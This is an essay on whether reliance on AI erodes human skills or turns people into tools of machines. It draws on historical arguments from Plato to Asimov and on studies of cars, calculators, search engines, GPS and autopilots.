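# Could people become tools of computers, and does dependence on intelligent machines weaken human ability?

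## What are the two worries, and where do they come from?

People have long worried that labour-saving inventions harm those who use them, and artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that once required human thought, has revived the worry in two forms. The worry about ability is that a person who leaves thinking to a machine may lose the power to think without it, much as someone who drives everywhere may lose fitness. The worry about control is that people may end up serving the purposes of their machines, or of whoever runs the machines, instead of their own. Writers often treat the two as one, but they rest on different premises, and a finding that settles one can leave the other unsettled.

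### The two arguments

The dependence argument has four steps:

1. Machines do a growing share of people's mental work.
2. People therefore practise that work less.
3. An ability that people do not practise declines, or in the young never forms.
4. So people become unable to do the work without the machine.

Few would dispute step 1. Step 2 holds only if people do not put the freed effort into other work of the same kind. An accountant who no longer adds up columns may spend the day on harder sums and stay just as sharp. Step 3 has to be tested by measurement, and it probably holds for some abilities more than others. Most adults can still ride a bicycle after ten years off it, but few can hold a conversation in a language they last spoke at school. The conclusion describes a harm only if the machine is sometimes missing or wrong, or if the ability was worth having for its own sake.

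The tool argument goes differently:

1. A person lets a machine's output decide what he or she does in some part of life.
2. The person cannot judge whether that output is good, or cannot replace the machine.
3. Someone who cannot judge the output does not know when to refuse it, and someone who cannot replace the machine cannot afford to.
4. So the person's effort goes to whatever purposes the machine serves.

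A machine can serve a purpose without wanting anything. When a delivery firm's software picks a driver's route, it serves a purpose the firm's managers chose, such as delivering more parcels an hour. The argument applies equally to the machines with goals of their own that some writers imagine. But a patient with a pacemaker cannot judge its timing and cannot do without it, yet nobody would call the patient its tool, because the device keeps the patient alive and the patient wants to live. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that the machine's purposes differ from the person's, and much depends on how often they do.

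Either argument can be true while the other is false. Some warehouse workers are subject to algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, times, rates or disciplines workers. A worker like this may be able to find every shelf without help, so she has lost no ability, but she still walks where the software sends her, at the pace it sets, because her employer owns the system and she needs the wage. The tool argument applies to her, but the dependence argument does not. The reverse is true of a man who has used a calculator for so long that he can no longer do long division. He depends on it for division, but he is nobody's tool, because the calculator has no purpose beyond getting the sum right, he can replace it cheaply, and he can check a suspicious answer against a rough guess.

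The two worries are connected when people who lose the ability to do a task also lose the ability to judge whether it was done well. A diner who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is burnt, but a patient who cannot read a scan has no way to tell a good reading from a bad one. The more a task is like reading a scan, the more dependence on machines adds to the worry that people could become tools of computers.

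### What exactly might decline

Suppose a tenant uses an AI chatbot to write to her landlord about a leaking roof. The letter is polite, cites the right clause of the lease and takes her three minutes. Its quality measures her *assisted performance*, how well a person does a task while using the machine. Then the chatbot goes down, and she spends an hour writing the next letter alone and forgets the clause. This letter measures her *unaided performance*, how well that person does the same task without the machine.

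Writing such letters is a skill that people learn by doing it. If she used to write good ones and got worse through lack of practice, that is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill she already had. Her son has had a chatbot since he was twelve and has never written a letter of complaint, so he never acquired the skill. This is a separate problem and perhaps a worse one, since she can probably recover the skill faster than he can learn it from scratch.

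We can learn little from either letter about her *general cognitive ability*, the broad capacities that intelligence tests aim to measure, such as reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). She uses these when she notices that the landlord's reply contradicts his previous one, plays cards or fills in a tax form. They could stay the same while her letters got worse. They might decline if she relied on a machine for enough of her other daily tasks, but one bad letter isn't evidence of that.

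Handing the letter to the chatbot is *cognitive offloading*, the use of something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or an AI, to reduce mental effort. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) discuss offloading in *Brainrot*, a paper on risks that they think AI safety researchers have neglected. They see it as a feature of every human technology and often harmless, noting that adults who already know arithmetic lose little or nothing by using a calculator. They also describe deskilling as a gradual, partial loss of a skill, so the useful questions are how much of the skill people lose and how fast.

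There is a philosophical dispute about whether unaided performance is the right thing to look at. Chalkidis and Søgaard contrast researchers who expect heavy use of digital tools to cause general mental decline with the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that a tool a person reliably draws on can count as part of that person's mind. On Clark and Chalmers's view, testing the tenant without her chatbot is a bit like testing her with part of her memory missing. One objection is that a company can withdraw a chatbot, raise its price or change its answers, but can't do any of this to a memory. This objection repeats the tool argument, since it concerns who controls the aid.

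### From Plato to Asimov

The dependence argument is at least as old as Plato. In his dialogue *Phaedrus* (available in English from the online classical library Perseus), Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters and recommended them to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that writing would make people forgetful, because those who trusted it would stop practising their memory. He said Theuth had found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". He also complained that pupils who read widely without a teacher would seem wise but be mostly ignorant. Socrates offers no evidence for any of this, and Phaedrus teases him for making up stories about Egypt. Socrates then adds his own objection, that a reader who questions a written text only ever gets the same words back. Thamus's objection about practice applies fully to chatbots, but this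 one does not, because a chatbot can answer questions.

The economist Adam Smith moved the argument to the workplace in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He argued that daily work forms most people's understanding, so a man who spends his life on a few simple operations never meets difficulties, loses the habit of solving them, and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become", even as he grows more dexterous at his trade. This claim is much broader than deskilling, because Smith thought the damage extended to reasoning, conversation and moral feeling. He attributed it to the narrowness of the job, which can occur without machines. He supported the claim by contrasting such workers with hunters and shepherds, whose varied work he thought kept their minds active, but he measured nothing.

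Smith did not think the decline inevitable. In *Book V* he also proposed parish schools to teach every child to read, write and keep accounts, with some geometry and mechanics instead of the little Latin usually taught. The public would pay only part of the schoolmaster's wage, because Smith thought a master paid wholly by the public would soon neglect his work. Everyone would have to pass an examination before setting up in a trade in a town. Even so, according to the article *Adam Smith on Public Provision of Education*, he remained sceptical of public provision. He wanted schools partly because he thought educated people were better at seeing through the self-interested complaints of political factions. This connects the two worries, since people whose judgement has dulled are easier to use.

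The American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson made a general law out of such losses: "For every thing that is given, something is taken." In *Self Reliance* (1841), he wrote that civilised man has built a coach but lost the use of his feet, owns a Geneva watch but cannot tell the hour by the sun, and keeps notebooks that impair his memory. Coach passengers plausibly have weaker legs than walkers, and researchers can measure how far the same is true of modern drivers. But no list of examples could establish that losses always match gains. Some of Emerson's evidence is also plainly bad. To show that civilised people have lost their natural strength, he relied on a traveller's tale that an axe wound heals within a day or two on a New Zealander who lives without such comforts.

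The best-known line on the subject is Henry David Thoreau's "men have become the tools of their tools", from *Walden* (1854). *Henry David Thoreau Quotations* records that he had already written the sentence in his journal on 14 July 1845. Thoreau was complaining about lost freedom, though people now quote the line about lost abilities. The man who picked fruit when he was hungry has become a farmer, he complained, and the man who sheltered under a tree has become a housekeeper. The farmer knows a good deal more than the fruit-picker, but he can no longer walk away, because the farm and the house need constant work and he has to pay for them. Thoreau is arguing that people become tools, not that dependence weakens their abilities.

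Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described how people could become tools of machines in his letter "Darwin among the Machines". The newspaper *The Press* published it in 1863 under the name Cellarius, according to Wikipedia's *Samuel Butler (novelist)*, and the blog Rough Type reprints it in full. Butler suggested that machines evolve, with their usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays among animals. People fuel machines, repair them and build the next generation, so "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them", without any machine having to intend it. He expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, kindly treated and probably better off. He then called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. Butler was at least half joking, and that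 last step is weak, because being unable to do without something, such as a city's sewers, doesn't make people its servants. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler seriously. He wrote that automation had turned Butler's idea of machines dominating people into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem", in a passage reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. His essay "The Machine Age", written in 1949 and excerpted by Beyond THC, explains that older machines replaced human energy, while the new computing machines tended to replace human judgement at all but the higher levels. Unlike Emerson's coach, which threatened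 people's legs, these machines did work that uses judgement, which people need in order to supervise machines.

In the preface to *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty of modern society, but he did not expect people to become mentally idle. In a passage from the book quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that machines would make "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence" and denied that the future would be a life of ease. If he was right, step 2 of the dependence argument fails, because people who direct powerful machines have to think harder than before. But people can decline to make that effort, and Wiener was warning them as much as forecasting.

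Isaac Asimov's short story "The Feeling of Power" (1958) takes the worry about dependence to its extreme. In a distant future, people rely on computers so fully that they can no longer count. Strictly speaking, nobody alive in the story has been deskilled, because they never had the skill. A low-grade technician, Myron Aub, works out pencil-and-paper arithmetic by studying how ancient computers did it. The military plans to use his discovery to replace the computers in warships and missiles with human crews, who are cheaper. Aub kills himself. In the story, people still become tools after recovering the lost ability, which makes them more useful as parts of the weapons.

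Modern versions of these arguments add little to their structure. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) argues that every tool removes the practice that maintains a skill, and that machines could match human intelligence simply because people got stupider. He concedes that literate people have worse memories than illiterate people but are no dumber, which illustrates the difference between a skill and general cognitive ability. Yet he still predicts a decline in human intelligence from the loss of skills. The scale of use, however, is new. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite an estimate that 700 million people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, by mid-2025, with about 70% of the traffic unrelated to work. They also searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling.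 A keyword search will miss some papers, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that these topics get little attention.

Machines can also now do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its own tasks unreliable. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, a figure nobody outside the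 company has checked. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) claimed a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. However, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Even so, jobs of that length are whole pieces of skilled work, and someone who hands one over gets little practice at it and then has to judge a day's work they did not do.

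## How good is the comparison with cars and physical fitness?

The modern version of Emerson's complaint about the coach is that AI will do to minds what cars did to bodies. Most people take the harm to bodies for granted. In the UK, the share of households with a car rose from 14% in 1951 to 78% in 2008, according to *The obesity epidemic*, a review of research on high-income countries, and people got heavier over the same decades. But food changed too, and car owners differ from other people in ways unrelated to driving. In *Exploring the links between population density, lifestyle, and being overweight*, a study of middle-aged and older Chinese adults, car owners had 3.6 times the odds of being overweight. Some of them may have bought a car because they already found walking hard. *Associations of health, physical activity and weight status with motorised travel* describes it as plausible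 both that cars make people heavier and that heavier people buy cars.

### Cars, desks and farms

Beijing's lottery for car permits created something close to an experiment. In January 2011 the city capped new cars at 240,000 a year and began giving out permits in a monthly draw. By mid-2012 an entrant had less than a 2% chance of winning in any month. *Physical activity and weight following car ownership in Beijing, China* (Anderson, Lu and Yang, 2019) compared 180 winners with 757 losers, using a survey from early 2016. Winning a permit led to an extra car 91% of the time. Because the winners were picked at random, the car is the most likely cause of any later difference between the groups.

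Winners immediately took nearly three fewer bus and subway rides a week than losers, who averaged 6.2. Their walking and cycling fell more slowly. Losers walked or cycled for 57 minutes a day. Winners did so for about 4 minutes less after two and a half years, a difference that could be due to chance, and 24 minutes less after five years. Average weight did not differ detectably between the groups, but among people aged 50 or over, winners were 10.3 kg heavier than losers after five years.

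The 10 kg weight figure is weak. The data are compatible with anything from half a kilogram to 20 kg, and the estimate depends on 193 people who reported their own weight. A direct test of whether the effect on weight grew with age fell short of statistical significance for the whole sample. StatsChat (2020), a New Zealand statistics blog, noted that the 10 kg estimate covers only people over 50, five years after the lottery. In the same age group, Anderson and colleagues also found a gap of 4.7 kg after about two and a half years, but it only just reached significance. The walking figure is better but also flawed. The five-year estimates come from a straight line fitted through people who had won at different dates, and the same line shows winners walking 16 minutes a day *more* than losers just after they won. That could be chance, but it suggests that the true decline is less steep than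 the line. The survey also had no questions about other exercise, so some winners may have made up the difference at a gym.

*The Effect of Owning a Car on Travel Behavior* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) used the same lottery and found that an extra car hardly changed how far people travelled or how long they spent travelling. So the winners seem mostly to have made similar journeys with less effort, as the comparison with AI requires. The size of the effect probably depends on the place. *Association of car ownership and physical activity*, an observational study in five countries, found that car owners in the United States got 24 fewer minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day than people without cars, while the gap in the other countries was 6 to 12 minutes.

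Work has changed as well as travel. Church, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, estimated that 48% of American private-sector jobs required at least moderate exertion in 1960, but only 20% did in 2008. They calculated that the energy used in an average working day fell by 140 calories for men and 124 for women. They used this decline in a model of body weight, which predicted that men in their forties would weigh an average of 89.7 kg by 2003–06. The actual average was 91.8 kg.

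Nobody measured how much energy these workers used, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Church and colleagues assigned each industry a typical level of exertion and multiplied it by the number of people employed there. They kept those levels fixed for five decades, although machines made factory work much lighter, so they may well have underestimated the decline in exertion. Other researchers had already concluded from food supply figures that extra eating could explain most or all of the weight gain. The two explanations can't both account for nearly all of it, so a good fit is poor evidence for either.

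An Old Order Amish community shows how active people can be without most modern machines. In *Physical activity in an Old Order Amish community*, Bassett and colleagues (2004) gave step counters to 98 adults in southern Ontario who don't drive or use electrical appliances and mostly farm with hard manual labour. The men averaged 18,425 steps a day and the women 14,196, compared with estimates of about 5,100 to 6,800 for American adults (*How many steps/day are enough?*). None of the men were obese, and 9% of the women were.

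This design can't separate the effect of not having cars from the effect of not having tractors, or either from the effects of Amish food and family life. *Thin Amish, high-fat diet aid backers of exercise*, The Vindicator's newspaper report on the research, says that Amish men in Holmes County, Ohio, were obese about as often as other men. Many Amish people there had left farming for trades such as woodworking, which suggests that farm labour mattered more than being Amish.

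A newer study, *Total daily energy expenditure has declined over the past three decades* (2023), complicates the story. It used measurements from 4,799 adults in the United States and Europe who drank water labelled with harmless isotopes. Researchers can calculate a person's total energy use from how fast the isotopes leave the body. After adjusting for age and body composition, they found that the energy people spent on activity had risen over thirty years, by roughly 240 calories a day in men and 100 in women. Total energy use had fallen because people burned less at rest.

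*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared energy use in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers. People in richer economies did not spend less energy on activity for their size. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, burned about as much energy in total for their size as Americans and Norwegians. Lower energy use could explain at most about a tenth of the extra body fat in rich countries, and McGrosky and colleagues provisionally attribute the rest to food.

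These results do not refute the lottery findings. Most of the 2023 data date from after 1990, while the decline in activity at work began by 1960, and people who volunteer for isotope studies may be unusually active. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* had already criticised earlier studies that found no decline in activity, because they relied on unrepresentative samples. But the newer studies are strong evidence against blaming cars and desks for most of the weight people have gained.

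They also show that this research has little to do with fitness itself. Fitness is what a person's body can do when needed, such as climb four flights of stairs without stopping, so it corresponds to unaided performance. The studies measured minutes walked, steps, calories and weight. They support step 2 of the dependence argument, that people practise less when a machine does the work. The evidence for step 3, that the ability then declines, comes from other studies, in which researchers tested people after they had trained or rested.

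### How a muscle weakens and how a skill fades

The body constantly breaks down and rebuilds muscle protein, which takes energy. The strain of use helps keep the rebuilding going. Without that strain, the body rebuilds less than it breaks down, and the fibres get thinner. Strength falls faster than size because the nervous system also gets worse at activating the fibres. In *Substantial skeletal muscle loss occurs during only 5 days of disuse* (2014), Wall and colleagues put a cast on one leg of each of 24 healthy young men. After five days the thigh muscle had lost 3.5% of its cross-section and 9% of its strength, and after two weeks 8.4% and 23%.

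Unlike a leg in a cast, a driver's legs still carry him to the car and round the supermarket, so they weaken only to the level that this walking supports. This matters for AI because most people who use a chatbot still do some of their own thinking.

A skill is a learned pattern held in the connections between brain cells, so it has no tissue that wastes away as muscle does. It becomes harder to use when those connections weaken or when later learning interferes. Psychologists still disagree about how much of forgetting is real loss and how much is failure to retrieve what is still there. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885, by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which suggests that much of it survives. Similarly, someone who used to lift weights usually regains strength faster than a beginner gains it.

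A muscle weakens in days, but a skill may last for months or decades, depending on the skill and how well the person learned it. Arthur and colleagues, in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), combined 53 studies and found that people who had not used a skill for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. That loss would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom tenth. Physical tasks held up better than mental ones, which fits the example of people who can still ride a bicycle but have forgotten a language they learned at school.

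But people don't entirely forget a language they stop using. Bahrick, in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. They lost much of it in the first three to six years, but then the loss nearly stopped for decades, and people who had originally learned more still knew more. If this holds for other skills, an accountant who starts using AI at fifty will still have a lot of skill to fall back on.

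The comparison with muscle is too optimistic for a trainee who starts with AI at twenty, because she has no earlier skill to rebuild. Everyone is born with leg muscles, and they respond to training at any age, so a child driven to school every day can take up running at thirty. But a child who never learns to construct an argument has to learn from the beginning as an adult, with a job and less time.

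### Does practice spread?

Exercise is useful largely because its effects spread. Cycling to work makes climbing stairs easier because both rely on the heart and lungs. If all thinking relied on a shared capacity that any hard mental work strengthened, then handing over enough mental work to machines might weaken every kind of thinking. The obvious candidate for such a capacity is general cognitive ability.

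Research on brain training tests this idea fairly directly. Commercial brain-training games promise that practising memory, attention and reasoning will help people in daily life. For *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people train online several times a week for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix of tasks like those in commercial games, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trainees got better at the tasks they practised, but they improved no more than the control group on other tests, even closely related ones. Six weeks is short, and a critic could say that ten minutes a day is too little training, as it would be for physical fitness.

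Later work answers part of that objection. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the studies that the industry's supporters cited. It found plenty of evidence that people improve at the practised task, less that they improve at similar tasks, and little that they do better in everyday life. The strongest evidence for the games comes from ACTIVE, an American trial with more than 2,800 older adults that tested ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing. Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted and not the others, and some gains were still detectable ten years later. A later analysis linked the speed training to a lower rate of dementia, so the question is still open.

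Mental practice therefore seems more like lifting weights with one arm than like cycling. If practising one mental task does little for the others, then giving up one task should do little harm to the others. The tenant who stops writing her own letters will probably reason about her taxes as well as before.

This inference could be wrong, because adding practice is different from removing it. A keen runner gains little fitness from one more mile a week but would lose a lot if confined to bed. Most people already use their minds all day, so brain training may add as little as the extra mile does, and no brain-training trial has studied what happens to people who stop thinking hard about most things. Research on schooling also suggests that a large enough amount of varied mental work does improve abilities beyond those practised. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve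 Intelligence?* (2018), combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points.

### What people do with the effort they save

Someone who drives instead of walking has few other everyday reasons to use his legs, but someone who stops doing arithmetic still has to think when he plans a holiday, follows football tactics or argues with his sister. This is probably why older mental aids did less damage than the comparison with cars would suggest. The comparison fits better as machines become more general. A calculator takes over only arithmetic, while a chatbot can also plan the holiday and draft the message to the sister, which could leave him with fewer other reasons to think.

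Machines can also free people to do harder work of the same kind, as Wiener expected of automation. Cars rarely do this, because driving to work doesn't lead people to harder walking, though driving to a mountain can. In mental work, machines often do. A programmer who no longer worries about how the computer stores each number can think about a more complicated program. But she gets that harder work only if someone wants the more complicated program. If her employer wants the same program sooner, from fewer people, she has nothing harder to do.

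People have also replaced some of their lost activity with deliberate exercise. Bassett told The Vindicator that it was a little ridiculous that "we drive to work, then go to the gym to walk on a treadmill". *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study* reports that, in a long-running Norwegian survey, the share of people with sedentary jobs rose from 35% in 1979–80 to 57% in 2015–16. The share who exercised almost every day rose from 19% to 28% between 2007–08 and 2015–16. The 2023 isotope study suggested that such exercise may have more than made up for physically easier jobs.

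Leisure exercise replaces this lost activity very unevenly, though. Church and colleagues calculated that 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week would have offset the whole decline they estimated in physical activity at work. About one American in four said they did that much, but when researchers used motion sensors instead of asking, only one in twenty did. *Obesity Prevalence by Occupation in Washington State, Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System* reports that leisure exercise varied significantly between occupations, and that truck drivers and cleaners were more often obese than people in jobs such as medicine. A sedentary doctor is more likely than a sedentary driver to have the money, time and nearby gym to exercise outside work.

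Mental exercise will probably divide people in a similar way, and it has two extra problems. First, an unfit person notices when he runs out of breath on the stairs, but someone whose letters are good because a chatbot writes them gets no such warning. Second, a treadmill builds general fitness, so it can replace the exercise people once got from ploughing, but research on brain training has found no mental equivalent. A doctor who lets software read her scans can't keep up that skill with crosswords and has to go on reading some scans herself. Measures that keep particular skills in use therefore matter more than general mental exercise.

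The comparison holds, but more narrowly than people usually claim. A machine that does a task for people reduces their practice, and in Beijing the full effect of cars took years to appear, so short studies of AI may miss a similar effect. An unpractised skill declines, but usually more slowly than a muscle, and more of it can be recovered. There is little evidence that giving up one mental task weakens the whole mind the way giving up all exercise weakens the whole body. The comparison with driving understates the problem for people who never learned the skill.

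## What happened to the skills that calculators, search engines, satellite navigation and autopilots took over?

Machines took over several kinds of mental work long before chatbots existed. Calculators do arithmetic, search engines look up facts that people would otherwise have to remember, satellite navigation finds the route, and autopilots do most of the flying on an airliner. Researchers have tested people on all four, so these cases are better evidence about mental ability than machines that replaced physical work. But few researchers tested the same people before and after the machine arrived. Most had to compare heavy users with light users, or one kind of task with another.

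### Calculators

Most research on calculators concerns schoolchildren, so it is more relevant to failing to learn a skill than to losing one. The results depend heavily on whether pupils could use a calculator in the test. If they could, higher scores mostly reflect the calculator's help rather than the pupils' own skill.

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, statistically pooled the results of 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. The average pupil who used a calculator alongside ordinary lessons did better at pencil-and-paper exercises and problem-solving than pupils who did not. Calculator users also liked mathematics more and felt more confident about it. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published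 the meta-analysis in a journal in 1986, and it helped calculators gain acceptance in classrooms.

A bad result in one grade out of thirteen could be chance. But pupils learn long multiplication and division around fourth grade, so calculators could plausibly do harm at that age.

Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (2003) pooled 54 studies. Pupils' calculation and problem-solving improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. Results on tests that excluded calculators were mixed but about the same overall, and Ellington found no sign that calculators had held pupils back.

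This is reassuring about adding calculators to arithmetic lessons, but it gives little evidence about what happens when calculators replace the lessons. Hembree's pupils still had traditional teaching and kept practising by hand, so step 2 of the dependence argument (that people practise less) hardly applied to them.

A smaller experiment suggests that weaker pupils are most at risk. According to Education Week (2008), the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her student Alexander Kmicikewycz found that calculators had a negative effect on pupils who struggled with multiplication. Calculator users completed more practice problems and made fewer errors, so their lessons probably looked successful. The likely explanation is that working out an answer helps a child remember it, which matters most when the child does not know it yet. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn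 to calculate for themselves and can then use calculators, even for basic multiplication.

The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews evidence on teaching, reached a similar view. Its *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that calculators help as long as teachers also teach mental methods. It gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6, which nobody would work out in their head. A pupil who knows that the answer should be near 4000 × 300, or 1.2 million, can still judge the calculator's result, and will realise that she has pressed a wrong key if the screen shows 123,000.

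Skill at arithmetic may be declining. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie report in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* that students in Canada and Northern Ireland became 25–40% less efficient at sums such as 34 + 17 over about twenty years, counting both speed and accuracy. Calculators are an obvious possible cause, but universities also admitted a larger share of young people over the period, and schools changed what they taught. Nobody has separated these causes. Slower addition alone matters little to someone with a phone, but it matters more if she also stops noticing when a bill is wrong.

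### Search engines

The best-known research on search engines is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), in which the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some believed the computer would save what they typed, and others believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be saved remembered less of it. In another, people saw which folder the computer had saved each statement in, and they remembered the folders better than the statements.

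Another well-known experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After difficult trivia questions, people named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower with words like "Google", apparently because the meaning distracted them.

This colour-naming experiment failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. They found a similar result in 62% of cases, and the effects were on average half the original size, according to McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, gives a p-value of 0.45 for the repeat of this experiment, which means that a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 45% of the time even if computer words did not distract people at all.

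Camerer and colleagues did not repeat the memory experiments, so this failure does not refute the whole study, though people often cite it as if it did. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* explains that Camerer and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original procedure, because Sparrow and colleagues did not supply materials or comments. That paper reports another attempt to find the colour-naming effect, which found no conclusive evidence for it.

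The memory result has held up better, but Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only when they had reason to trust the computer to keep the file. This makes sense, because people who doubt that a file will be kept have a reason to remember what is in it.

Sparrow and colleagues' findings may not be specific to the internet. The British Psychological Society pointed out that their participants did not use it, and that writing the trivia in a notebook or telling it to a friend might have had the same effect. Wegner himself had argued since the 1980s that couples divide up what they need to remember, so that one knows the birthdays and the other knows where the insurance papers are. On this view, people rely on a search engine much as they rely on a spouse, though it holds far more information.

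Saving information may also free people to learn other things. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, had people study one computer file and then another. Those who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and they measured which facts people chose to memorise. None of them tested whether years of searching make people worse at memorising when they try. They are good evidence of cognitive offloading, but almost none of deskilling. People who lose access to a search engine will lack the facts they never memorised, but they can still learn them.

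### Satellite navigation

Navigation research comes closer to measuring a lost ability. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young adults in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. They estimated how many hours each person had spent using GPS, then put them in virtual mazes without it. In each maze, paths led out from a centre, with landmarks such as mountains and trees around the edge, and people had to learn which paths held objects.

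People can learn such a maze in two ways. They can build a mental map of where each path lies in relation to the landmarks, which relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Or they can learn a routine, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids, which is much like following GPS instructions. To find out which way people had used, Dahmani and Bohbot changed which paths they had to choose between, so that the routine led them the wrong way but the map still worked.

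People with more GPS experience did somewhat worse after this change. They also drew poorer maps of a second maze and noticed fewer of its landmarks. These links were weak. The correlation between GPS hours and map drawing was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5% of the differences between people in map drawing. Only 9 of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance were statistically reliable. Heavy GPS users paid less attention to where they were, but they learned the mazes in about as many attempts as everyone else.

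Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for retesting. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests, with a correlation as strong as −0.68. But with only 13 people, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.10 (barely any link) to −0.91 (a nearly perfect one).

People with poor spatial memory might also use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation, noting that heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to actual ability. In one maze they were unrelated to any measure of performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse after the paths changed. So people with weak spatial memory could easily have used GPS more without thinking of themselves as bad navigators.

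*How is GPS used?*, a 2024 paper, lists several studies that link dependence on GPS with a poorer sense of direction, more anxiety about getting lost and more difficulty learning the layout of new places. These links don't show that GPS causes the problems, because people who are already anxious about getting lost may use it more. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use GPS or go without it for a few years, and few drivers would agree to that.

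Studies of London taxi drivers provide better evidence about cause, although they concern gaining an ability. To get a licence, trainees spend years memorising some 25,000 streets and the routes between them, known as "the Knowledge". In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers* (2000), Eleanor Maguire and colleagues scanned 16 drivers and found that the back of the hippocampus was larger than in other men, and larger still in those who had driven for longer. In 2006 Maguire's group compared taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who face the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers again had more tissue there, so driving alone doesn't explain the difference.

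Still, people born with a large hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 trainees at the start of training, when they did not differ from a comparison group, and again three to four years later. The back of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in the comparison group. Trainees were not randomly assigned to pass or fail, and those who passed had studied about twice as many hours a week, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is still good evidence that intensive practice changes an adult brain.

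The successful trainees also got worse at one task, redrawing a complicated figure from memory. After qualifying, they did it less well than the comparison group, so learning London's streets may have weakened other kinds of spatial memory.

This research doesn't show that GPS shrinks the brain, because taxi drivers navigate far more than other people, while ordinary drivers with GPS navigate only a little less than those without it. If the GPS fails, the harm to a motorist in a city is small because he can stop and ask for directions, but a sailor or a hill walker might be in real danger.

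### Autopilots

In aviation, the loss of a skill can kill people within minutes. The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft, and argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder.

She starts with designers, who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as they can. That leaves the operators to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

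An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use. A once-expert operator may correct too much, then too little, making the plant swing above and below its target. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

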